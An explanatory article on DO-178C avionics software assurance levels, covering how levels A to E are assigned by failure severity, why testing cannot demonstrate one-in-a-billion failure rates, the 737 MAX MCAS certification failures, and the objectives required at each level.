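# Assurance levels in DO-178C avionics software, and whether alignment research claims could be graded the same way

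## What is DO-178C, and why does it grade software by the harm a fault could do?

Aviation authorities use DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, to judge the software on civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards organisation, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the same text a month later as ED-12C. DO-178C sorts software into five levels, A to E, by the worst effect that a fault could have on the aircraft and the people aboard. Level A is for software that could bring the aircraft down, and level E is for software that cannot affect safety. The developer must produce more evidence that the software meets its requirements at higher levels. DO-178C sets no maximum failure rate for software at any level, although safety analysis of aircraft hardware routinely uses failure rates.

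### Editions and legal status

The first edition of DO-178 dates from 1982 and the second, DO-178A, from 1985. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that work on a complete rewrite began in 1989 and ended in December 1992 with DO-178B. The 1982 edition graded software as critical, essential or non-essential, and DO-178A used levels 1 to 3. DO-178B introduced the present five levels, along with tables of what each one requires.

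DO-178C is a much lighter revision. The joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee worked on it from March 2005 to November 2011 and was told to keep it compatible with DO-178B unless there was good reason not to. Much of the new material went into a companion document on software tools and three supplements on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof applied to software).

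The FAA recognises DO-178C through an advisory circular rather than a law. The circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), numbered AC 20-115D, describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software meets the airworthiness regulations. A company may propose another means, but if it uses this one, it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in its counterpart, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), and adds that an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it product by product.

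Both authorities also let a company keep using its DO-178B processes on new projects if those processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software at the same or a higher level, and meet a few other conditions. A company that does this may not declare that its software satisfies DO-178C.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines, because many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between systems that look separate. Software therefore does not receive its own certificate under either edition.

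As of December 2026, no new edition of the core document is on the way. EUROCAE's page for its aviation software working group, *WG-117*, lists revisions of three companion documents, with target dates in 2029 and 2030, but none of ED-12C itself. RTCA's *FAA PMC Report June 2026* (2026) lists a planned supplement on commercial and open-source software and a matching new edition of the FAA circular. It is not settled how high an assurance level such software could reach. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records that when a member raised the question at the December 2025 meeting, the FAA and EASA representatives replied that they needed more information.

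### The five levels

Each level corresponds to a class of failure condition, which is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants caused by one or more failures. Safety engineers identify the aircraft's possible failure conditions, and the software's level matches the worst one it could cause or contribute to.

| Level | Failure condition | Effect | Example function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | Primary flight control on a fly-by-wire aircraft |
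| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded or unwell to rely on | Cabin-pressure warning |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | Flight management system |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | Data link for the airline's routine messages |
| E | No safety effect | None | Passenger entertainment |

The functions are only examples. The harm a fault can do depends on the rest of the aircraft, so the same function may need a higher level on one aircraft type than on another.

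The classes are based on a rule that the worse a failure condition is, the rarer it must be. Under the regulators' guidance, a catastrophic condition should have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour, a hazardous condition 10⁻⁷, and a major condition 10⁻⁵. Rushby derives the 10⁻⁹ figure in two ways. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10⁷ hours in all, and each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per system. If none of those 100 conditions is to be expected in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second derivation starts from the record of older aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours. System failures caused a tenth of those accidents, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour, and dividing that rate among 100 conditions again gives 10⁻⁹.

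A limit of one in a billion is reasonable because fleets are large. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That estimate covers only one of the many critical systems on an aircraft.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

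Engineers can often support a figure like this for hardware. Parts wear out, break or suffer from interference, and engineers can measure how often by testing many copies. Redundancy lowers the failure rate further. If two parts each fail once in 10⁵ hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10¹⁰ hours.

Software does not wear out. As Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out, its faults are design errors, present from the first day. Every copy has them, so a second computer running the same program on the same inputs produces the same wrong answer. Failures still look random from outside, because the program meets a varying stream of inputs and only some of them trigger a fault. If each input has a probability p of triggering one, and the program handles K inputs an hour,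 the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

A flight-control program may read its inputs ten times a second. To keep the probability of failure over a ten-hour flight below 10⁻⁹, the probability of failure on each reading must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Running a program for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure would not be enough to show with high confidence that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. With a constant failure rate λ, the probability of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). For 99% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, the test must be long enough that a program exactly at the limit would pass only 1% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.01 gives T = 4.6/λ, or about 4.6 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is more than 500,000 years.

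Running many copies at once may not make the test practical. Butler and Finelli took a target ten times stricter (10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight) and found that a statistically respectable test would last 342 years even with 10,000 copies running. They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving a thousand more. An observer who wants even odds on a billion hours needs to have seen a billion hours without failure, or to have had a strong and well-founded belief in the program before the test began.

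Three shortcuts look promising. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which debugging improves a program. Butler and Finelli tried this by fitting curves to published data on how the failure rates of six programs changed as bugs were removed. On those curves, waiting for the last necessary bug to appear would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The wait is so long because the faults that often cause errors turn up early, leaving those that rarely do. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

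Another is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Versions might still be independent enough at much lower failure rates, but showing this would require the same impossibly long testing.

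The third shortcut, faster testing, has improved since 1993. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computers make very long simulated tests feasible. But it remains uncertain whether the simulated inputs are like those of real flight, and whether the method of checking the answers is correct. Even a one-in-a-thousand doubt about either would be far too large to support a claim of one in a billion. They found their original message still valid.

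### What the authorities judge instead

The committees behind DO-178 had come to much the same view. Littlewood and Strigini quote a passage, from the 1985 edition and a draft of DO-178B, in which the committee explains that it had looked at ways to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification, but trusted none of them enough to set numerical requirements. DO-178C takes the same position on methods that predict reliability from development data. In the wording reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, those methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

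The remaining evidence is about the development: what the developer specified, how the code follows from it, who checked each step and what the tests covered. DO-178C requires more of this evidence when a fault could do more harm. Grading by harm is workable because engineers can reason about what a wrong output would do to an aircraft before anyone writes the code.

Littlewood and Strigini objected that the authorities required a very low failure probability and, being unable to prove it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". A development method's good record does not prove such a low probability either. If a method has met its target in all of n past projects, and the observer starts with no other information, the probability that it will meet the target in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 after ten successes in ten projects. They proposed admitting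 this limit openly and designing systems so that no single program has to be that reliable.

By 2011 they noted, with some irritation, that others were citing their argument to defend DO-178B, on the grounds that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, it was right for the standard not to require it. The defenders have a point about the demonstration, but the impossibility of measuring the rate is no evidence that following the standard achieves it.

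Level A therefore means that the developer has produced the evidence DO-178C requires for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, not that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. That figure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, applies to the failure condition, and there is no formula for converting between it and a software level. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because the higher levels require more evidence that the software is correct, while the safety requirement is for a lower rate of failure. The most promising answer he finds is that such evidence raises the probability that the software has no dangerous fault at all, in which case it will never fail dangerously however long it flies. That would explain why the higher levels require more evidence, but it still doesn't give a failure probability for each level.

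### A small example

DO-178C sets objectives, each of which is one thing the developer must show, with some freedom in how to show it. Level A has 71 objectives and level E has none.

Suppose the designers of an imaginary aircraft decide that a horn must sound when the cabin air becomes as thin as the outside air at 10,000 feet. The software team turns this into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, such as sound the horn within two seconds of the cabin passing that threshold. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. For example, the software might have to read the sensor ten times a second and switch on the horn after five successive readings past the threshold. The programmer then writes the code.

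Verification means checking each of these products against the one before it, by review, analysis or test. Suppose someone writes "fifty successive readings" in the low-level requirement. Fifty readings take five seconds and the high-level requirement allows two, so a reviewer who compares the two documents can catch the mistake before any code exists. That comparison serves one objective, that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. If the programmer instead treats a reading in metres as feet, a review may miss the error, but a test that feeds in a reading just past the threshold and waits for the horn will catch it.

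But if the designers had written 14,000 feet by mistake, the requirements, code and tests could all agree with one another and the horn would still sound too late. Holloway and Graydon found that the whole argument of DO-178C depends on the requirements given to the software team and on the safety process that sets the level, both of which come from outside the standard.

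## How is a level assigned to a piece of software, and what happens when it is wrong?

The aircraft's safety engineers choose the level before the software team starts working with DO-178C. They usually follow ARP4754, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761, on methods of safety assessment, both published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The engineers list what the aircraft has to do, work out how each function could fail and how bad that would be, and give the function a level. They then give a level to each piece of software or electronic hardware, called an item, that carries out the function.

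### From function to failure condition

The first step is a functional hazard assessment. Engineers take a function, such as slowing the aircraft on the runway, and ask what would happen if it stopped working, worked badly or started when it should not. Losing the brakes with a warning and losing them without one are separate failure conditions, and the second is probably worse because the pilots have no chance to choose a longer runway. At this stage it does not matter whether the brakes are hydraulic or electric, since the effect on the aircraft is the same.

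The engineers repeat the exercise for each system as its design takes shape. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its advisory circular for large aircraft (AC 25.1309-1B), warns that failure conditions which are minor or major by themselves may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. It calls for the assessment early in a project, so that the results can shape the design, and for updates as the design changes. The method depends heavily on experience, and engineers have no formula for confirming that their list of failure conditions is complete.

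Each condition then receives one of the five classes. The circular describes how conditions in each class affect the people on board and sets how often they may occur.

| Failure condition | Effect on passengers and cabin crew | Effect on pilots | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | About 10⁻³ or less |
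| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort, or significantly more work | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Distress or workload too great for them to do their tasks reliably | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacity | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

"Multiple" means two or more, so a hazardous condition can kill at most one person. The average probability is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur in the life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The FAA allows the calculated probability to exceed the limit by up to a factor of two for a major condition and three for a hazardous or catastrophic one, so 3 × 10⁻⁹ can be acceptable for a catastrophic condition. The figure for minor conditions is only a reference,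 and nobody has to calculate their probability.

It is also a requirement that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophic condition. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is.

Circumstances can move a condition up or down the table. Bad weather or smoke in the cockpit makes a failure worse, while a second system that does the same job, or a pilot who notices and corrects the problem, makes it milder. The FAA accepts pilot action as a reason for a lower class, though not as a replacement for good design, and tells engineers to consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all. But it does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If the pilots can be expected to recognise the problem, and the response would not overload them, engineers may assume the pilots will respond, and can lower the class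 of the failure on that basis without assigning a probability to the response.

### From failure condition to level

A function's worst failure condition determines its level, on the same scale from A to E. ARP4754 calls this the functional development assurance level, and calls the level of each item the item development assurance level. DO-178C's software level is the item development assurance level for software.

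The probability limit covers parts that fail at random, and the level covers mistakes in requirements, design or code. In *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), which records a consultation on a change to its guidance, the European agency EASA explained that it translates "extremely improbable" into confidence in the development process, at level A. EASA had proposed to list that confidence among its safety objectives. Airbus objected that this was entirely new, and Boeing warned that some of the wording might suggest a link between a failure's probability and its level. EASA withdrew the passage. Textron Aviation pointed out that the regulation itself described no relationship between severity and level. That relationship is a convention set out in guidance and industry documents.

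Some parts do not need this kind of development process. If engineers can test and analyse a simple valve completely, EASA accepts that as equivalent to level A.

### How the design of a system can lower a level

Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if two independent things both go wrong. ARP4754 then allows them to share the burden. It calls the things that must go wrong together a functional failure set, and each of them a member. For a catastrophic condition, revision A (2010) gives these options:

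- If the set has one member, that member is level A.
- If it has several independent members, either one is level A or two are level B. The others can be lower, but not below level C.

No member may have a lower level than its own worst effect requires. Adding members does not lower the requirement further, so a set of five independent members still needs one member at level A or two at level B. Revision B, which SAE published in December 2023, kept the general principles and moved the details of assigning levels into a new edition of ARP4761. SAE left larger changes for a future revision C.

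Suppose the imaginary aircraft with the cabin horn also has a computer that moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. If the computer drives the elevator fully down near the ground, the aircraft will crash, so this is a catastrophic condition. With only one computer, the software would be level A. The design would still be unacceptable, because one broken chip could cause the crash.

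The designers therefore add a monitor. It has its own sensors, calculates where the elevator should be, and disconnects the first computer if their results differ. The pilots then fly with a mechanical backup. A crash now requires both a wrong command and a monitor that fails to detect it. The designers can choose level A for the command software and level C for the monitor, or level B for both.

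They also have to check what could happen if the monitor alone malfunctioned. It might disconnect a healthy computer and leave the pilots with heavy controls. If that is a major failure condition, level C is still enough for the monitor. If it is hazardous, the monitor must be level B, and the computer can be level A or B. Without the mechanical backup, a needless disconnection would be catastrophic, and the monitor would have to be level A.

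The options also depend on how independent the two channels really are:

| What the channels share | Level of the requirements | Level of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A and C, or B and B | A and C, or B and B |
| The same requirements, with separately developed software | A | A and C, or B and B |
| The same program | A and C, or B and B | A |

If both channels run the same program, one coding mistake can produce the wrong command and also stop the monitor from noticing. Syiad Al-Duri, commenting on the proposal from EASA, observed that a catastrophic condition can then arise without any part failing. Separate programs written from one faulty requirement can also go wrong together, so the requirements stay at level A. Even with separate requirements and programs, the credit depends on different teams making different mistakes, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment put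 in doubt.

Designers can calculate the risk from hardware failures, but there is no equivalent calculation for a mistake in the software. Suppose the command computer's hardware sends a wrong command once in 10⁶ hours. The monitor's hardware fails once in 10⁵ hours, and nobody notices until a test that runs every 100 hours. The chance that the monitor has already failed when it is needed is at most 100/10⁵, or one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the limit. If the command computer failed ten times as often, the chance that the monitor had already failed would have to be ten times smaller, and the FAA circular contains the same trade-off. Designers must first remove hidden failures like this one as far as is practical, and a self-test every time the computer starts would be an obvious improvement.

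### Small aircraft

Regulators accept lower software levels on small aircraft for failures of the same severity. Under the FAA's 2011 guidance, AC 23.1309-1E, software in a primary system that could cause a catastrophe needs only level C on a single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds. The level rises to B on heavier aircraft and to A on commuter aircraft. The probability limit for a catastrophic condition is also looser on the lightest class, at 10⁻⁶ per hour.

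The FAA's derivation of that figure is much like Rushby's second derivation of 10⁻⁹. Light aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, and dividing that among ten possible catastrophic conditions gives 10⁻⁶ for each. If the FAA demanded airliner standards, many owners could not afford equipment that would make them safer. So a level depends on the harm, on what society already tolerates, and on what the evidence would cost.

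### A wrong level and a wrong requirement

Either the level or the system requirements can be wrong when they reach the software team, with different results.

Holloway and Graydon consider software that is assigned level D although it could contribute to a catastrophe. The team does less checking than it should, so critical errors are more likely to enter the program and remain there. If the assigned level is too high, the team spends money on unnecessary evidence.

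A wrong requirement, like the 14,000-foot threshold for the cabin horn, is a mistake about what to build. The requirements may fail to cover a dangerous state, or even require the software to enter one. Holloway and Graydon add that DO-178C alone would not be enough for industries where software developers write their own requirements.

Software teams have one way to report back to the safety engineers. They often have to add requirements of their own, which DO-178C calls derived requirements, and they must send these to the engineers for assessment. But this does not oblige anyone to reconsider the requirements the team was given.

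### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had both problems. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different place. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with that of its predecessors. MCAS was software in the flight control computer. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air (a high angle of attack), MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail.

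On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA then invited specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join its own in a Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the most detailed public account of how MCAS went through certification. The team worked for about four months and relied on preliminary accident reports, and its recommendations did not need every member's agreement. But it examined Boeing's certification documents directly.

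#### How the function changed

Boeing first wanted MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and based it on a function already used on a military tanker version of the 767. During flight tests, the MAX also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in revision D of its requirements and certified the aircraft with revision E. According to a summary of the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610 by AirInsight, an aviation news site, the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser also rose to 2.5 degrees.

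Boeing did not update the safety assessment after revision C. It had decided that high speed was the critical case, so extending MCAS to low speeds seemed to need no new analysis. The JATR team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after that revision.

In early 2016, around the time of revision D, Boeing also removed its description of MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual. As a result, the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of the function.

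#### How Boeing classified a false activation

Boeing classed unintended movement of the stabiliser by MCAS as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which an aircraft spends nearly all its time. It reasoned that the pilots could counter the movement with the elevator alone, and could use the trim switches to relieve the force on the controls. According to AirInsight's summary, the major rating meant that Boeing did not have to carry out the two more rigorous analyses required for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. These are failure modes and effects analysis, which works out the effects of each part failing, and fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

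Boeing also had a hazardous rating for MCAS, which carries a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. It met that limit partly by factoring in a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its wider operational envelope. This meant MCAS itself could fail about once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The JATR team said this was not standard practice and that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests.

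#### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

Both ratings depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance for flight tests commonly allows a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. According to the JATR team, manufacturers appeared to have turned this into a design assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. If the pilot did nothing, the stabiliser would move 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds.

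The JATR team found no studies to support the four seconds. The three-second reaction time dates to at least 1968, when pilots watched their autopilots more closely. A test pilot also knows which failure is coming and what to do. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they were expecting.

Boeing also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would return the aircraft to balance each time. According to AirlineRatings, another news site, the Indonesian investigators noted that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees or repeated false activations in a flight simulator, and they linked this to the lower hazard rating. Boeing's assumption about repeated activations was thus part of the reason it did not test them.

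A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off other cockpit warnings, which can distract the pilots from the moving stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the accident pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessments. According to the board's announcement of its recommendations, investigators also found that FAA guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on how to allow for several alerts at once.

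#### What the reviewers concluded

The JATR team concluded that Boeing never assessed MCAS as one complete function. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revised from the previous 737's, and reused parts of the old safety assessment without enough checking. The team had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to record a design it had already chosen, when it should have used them to shape the design.

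Boeing had analysed what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor failed completely while the other gave a false reading. It had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a false reading from a single sensor far more dangerous, which Boeing could not have found by analysing only the worst case.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice the error. It first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing's own certification staff. That staff numbered about 1,500, and the FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, of whom 24 were engineers. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but separate groups each received only part of the information. The team believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have asked for a special analysis of this new use of the stabiliser, and that the analysis would probably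 have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. Boeing had based its "major" rating on the assumption that this would not happen.

#### What a higher level would have caught

Boeing's hazardous rating for MCAS already corresponds to level B, so the correct rating would have raised the software level by only one step, to A. The flight control computer also performs other functions, which might have required a higher level anyway.

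The faults were in the requirements Boeing set for the software. The first two safety issues that the FAA (2021) listed in its review of the redesigned aircraft were the use of a single sensor and the way MCAS reset itself and issued repeated commands. Level A would have required stronger evidence that the code met its requirements, but a program that moves the stabiliser whenever one sensor reads too high can pass every such check if its requirements specify that behaviour. Level A might have caught a coding mistake, such as moving the stabiliser at the wrong speed, but no such mistake caused the crashes.

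A catastrophic rating would have mattered much more because of the other rules that come with it. Boeing would have had to do the two rigorous analyses and meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Above all, it could not have allowed a single failure to cause the condition, so a design that relied on one sensor would have been unacceptable. These rules apply to the system before the software team receives its requirements, and they could have led Boeing to correct the flawed requirement. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and move the stabiliser only a limited distance.

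So the wrong classification did cause harm, mainly by letting the flawed requirement through. Correcting the software level alone would probably have changed very little. Even a correct classification would have helped only if Boeing had analysed the version of MCAS it finally installed.

### What has changed since

In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The Act also required the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them, and the agency did so in its 2024 circular.

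Under the circular, which replaced guidance from 1988, manufacturers who rely on pilots to deal with a failure should verify that the aircraft will warn the pilots, that the pilots will recognise the warning, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. Engineers should do this with pilots and human-factors specialists, and may need simulator or flight tests to confirm the result. Engineers who checked this properly would have questioned the four-second assumption behind MCAS.

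The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the regulation at the same time, taking effect on 26 September 2024. The JATR team had urged the FAA to hurry with this update, but most of it is older than the MAX accidents. It grew out of recommendations that industry working groups had completed by 2010, many of which EASA adopted years before the FAA's rule. Its main addition concerns catastrophes that need two failures, one of which may stay hidden for more than one flight, as with the dead monitor in the elevator example. One faulty sensor was enough to trigger MCAS, and the regulation already banned single failures that cause a catastrophe. That ban did not protect the MAX because Boeing had not classed the condition as catastrophic.

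## What must be shown at each level, and who may check it?

Once the level is settled, the software team must meet the objectives DO-178C sets for it. There are 71 at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. The team must meet some of them with independence, which roughly means that people do not check their own work. This applies to 30 objectives at level A, 18 at level B, 5 at level C and 2 at level D.

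| What the objectives concern | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Development | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Verification | 9 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| Configuration management (tracking versions and changes) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quality assurance | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dealing with the regulator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 62 | 69 | 71 |
| Of which with independence | 2 | 5 | 18 | 30 |

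Verification accounts for 34 of the 45 objectives that separate level D from level A.

The totals make the levels look more alike than they are, because objectives vary greatly in effort. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but one of them is MC/DC, a demanding form of test coverage that applies throughout the program. Agreeing the plans with the regulator is also an objective, but a team may need to do it only once. An objective can also become harder at a higher level without changing the total. For twelve verification objectives, engineers may check their own work at level C but need a second person to check it at level B. The six configuration management objectives are the same at every level, but they cover more of the project's documents as the level rises. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) points out that DO-178C warns against using its tables of objectives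 as checklists, because the tables leave out part of what compliance involves.

Holloway and Graydon rewrote the objectives as an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, starting at level D and working up. They separated the main argument, that the software meets its requirements, from what they call the confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe the evidence for the main one. Most of what the higher levels add belongs to the confidence argument.

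The cabin horn can illustrate all four levels. Its high-level requirement sets the two-second limit, and its low-level requirements specify five successive readings, taken ten times a second, above 10,000 feet.

### Level D: the requirements and the finished program

The main argument at level D is that the high-level requirements properly reflect what the system requires of the software, and that the executable object code (the compiled program that runs on the aircraft) satisfies those requirements. No level D objective requires anyone to review the source code.

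For the horn, a reviewer compares the high-level requirement with the system requirement it came from. The reviewer records that the high-level requirement complies with the system requirement, that it is accurate and consistent, and that each can be traced to the other. Testers then run the compiled program and check that it works on the aircraft's type of computer. One test raises the cabin altitude past 10,000 feet and times the horn. Others check robustness with abnormal input, such as an impossible pressure or no signal. Together, the tests must cover every high-level requirement.

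If the 10,000-foot threshold is in a separate settings file (a "parameter data item file" in DO-178C), someone must also check that the file is correct and complete. If the horn's software shares a computer with other programs and relies on partitions to keep them apart, the team must also show that the partitions work.

The confidence argument at this level is mostly about orderly work. The team plans what it will do, labels every version, records problems and controls changes. Holloway and Graydon explain that without problem reports, someone might find a fault that nobody ever fixes. They also explain that without a record of which compiler the team used, nobody could be sure of rebuilding the same program later, since another version might produce slightly different code.

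The evidence for the horn would therefore be the plans, the high-level requirement and its review, the test cases and results, the links between requirements and tests, and records of versions, problems and quality audits. A final summary for the regulator compares the work with the plans.

This evidence can miss mistakes. If the programmer forgets to restart the count when a reading falls back below the threshold, the horn still sounds in time when the cabin really loses pressure, so the software passes the timing test. But five stray readings spread over a flight could also set off the horn.

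### Level C: the steps in between

Level C adds 36 objectives to those of Level D, the largest increase from one level to the next. Most of them concern the low-level requirements, the software architecture (how the program is divided into parts that communicate) and the source code.

Holloway and Graydon first placed the low-level requirements in the main argument, then moved them to the confidence argument with the agreement of several DO-178C experts. The aircraft depends on what the finished program does. Checking each intermediate step gives people more reason to believe the program is correct and more chances to find errors.

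A reviewer now compares the horn's low-level requirements with the high-level one, so the team would catch "fifty successive readings" before anyone writes code. A reviewer also checks the architecture, including how the part that reads the sensor passes its result to the part that controls the horn. The source code must comply with the low-level requirements and the architecture. The team also writes standards for its requirements, design and code, and reviewers check that the work follows them.

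The high-level requirements also receive closer attention. They must be verifiable, so they could require the horn to sound "within two seconds" but not "promptly". Their algorithms must be accurate, especially at discontinuities, where a small change in the input makes the output jump, as happens with the horn at 10,000 feet.

Testers also write tests from the low-level requirements. A tester might give the program four readings past the threshold, then one below it, then one more past it, and check that the horn stays silent. That test would expose the programmer's failure to restart the count.

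Someone must now also confirm that the test procedures are correct and that the team has explained any unexpected results. The tests must cover all the low-level requirements, run every statement in the program (statement coverage), and exercise the connections through which its parts exchange data and control one another. The horn's file would also include the low-level requirements, the design, the source code, the written standards, a review of each, a second set of tests and a coverage report.

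Even so, no objective at this level or any higher one directly requires the team to show that its requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C calls for its documents to be complete but does not consistently specify how to demonstrate this. They suspect that assessors differ in how much proof they ask for, which may be one reason companies report such different amounts of work to get approval.

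### Level B: hardware, testability and a second person

Level B adds seven objectives. Three require the high-level requirements, low-level requirements and architecture to suit the computer that will run the program. For example, a requirement to read the horn's sensor ten times a second is unsuitable if the computer can't read it that often. Three more require the low-level requirements, architecture and source code to be verifiable. The seventh is decision coverage, which means the tests make each decision in the program come out both true and false.

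The horn's file would gain a compatibility analysis, perhaps with timing figures for the processor, reviews of whether each product can be verified, and a more detailed coverage report. It would also have to show who did what, because independent verification begins at level B. Programmers can review their own code against the low-level requirements at level C, but someone else has to do it at level B.

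### Level A: more reason to believe the same thing

Holloway and Graydon's main argument for level A reuses the whole argument for level B and adds nothing to it. The two levels differ only in confidence.

One of the two additional objectives is MC/DC, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. The other concerns object code that nobody can trace to the source code. A compiler sometimes adds instructions, for example to check that the program does not read past the end of a list. Tests that cover all of the source code may never exercise those instructions, so the team has to verify them separately. DO-178B implied this objective in its text but left it out of its tables, and DO-178C made it explicit.

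The horn's file would gain an MC/DC report, an analysis of any code that the compiler added, and a second person's sign-off on twelve more checks. Its requirements and code could be the same as at level D. A higher level doesn't make the horn louder or faster or give it a spare sensor, so the system's designers would have to make any such change.

### What counts as independence

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. Verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer does it, or when a tool does a check equivalent to a person's. This is meant to keep one person's misunderstanding from affecting both the item and the check on it.

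Independence applies to each item, so two programmers can review each other's code, even if they share an office and a manager. The official discussion paper on independence says that it requires neither a different company nor a different reporting structure, according to the summary in *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* by LDRA, a company that sells verification tools. *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group run jointly by RTCA and EUROCAE, takes a similar view of software tools. For the two most demanding grades of tool, the people who developed a tool should not write the cases for checking it in use.

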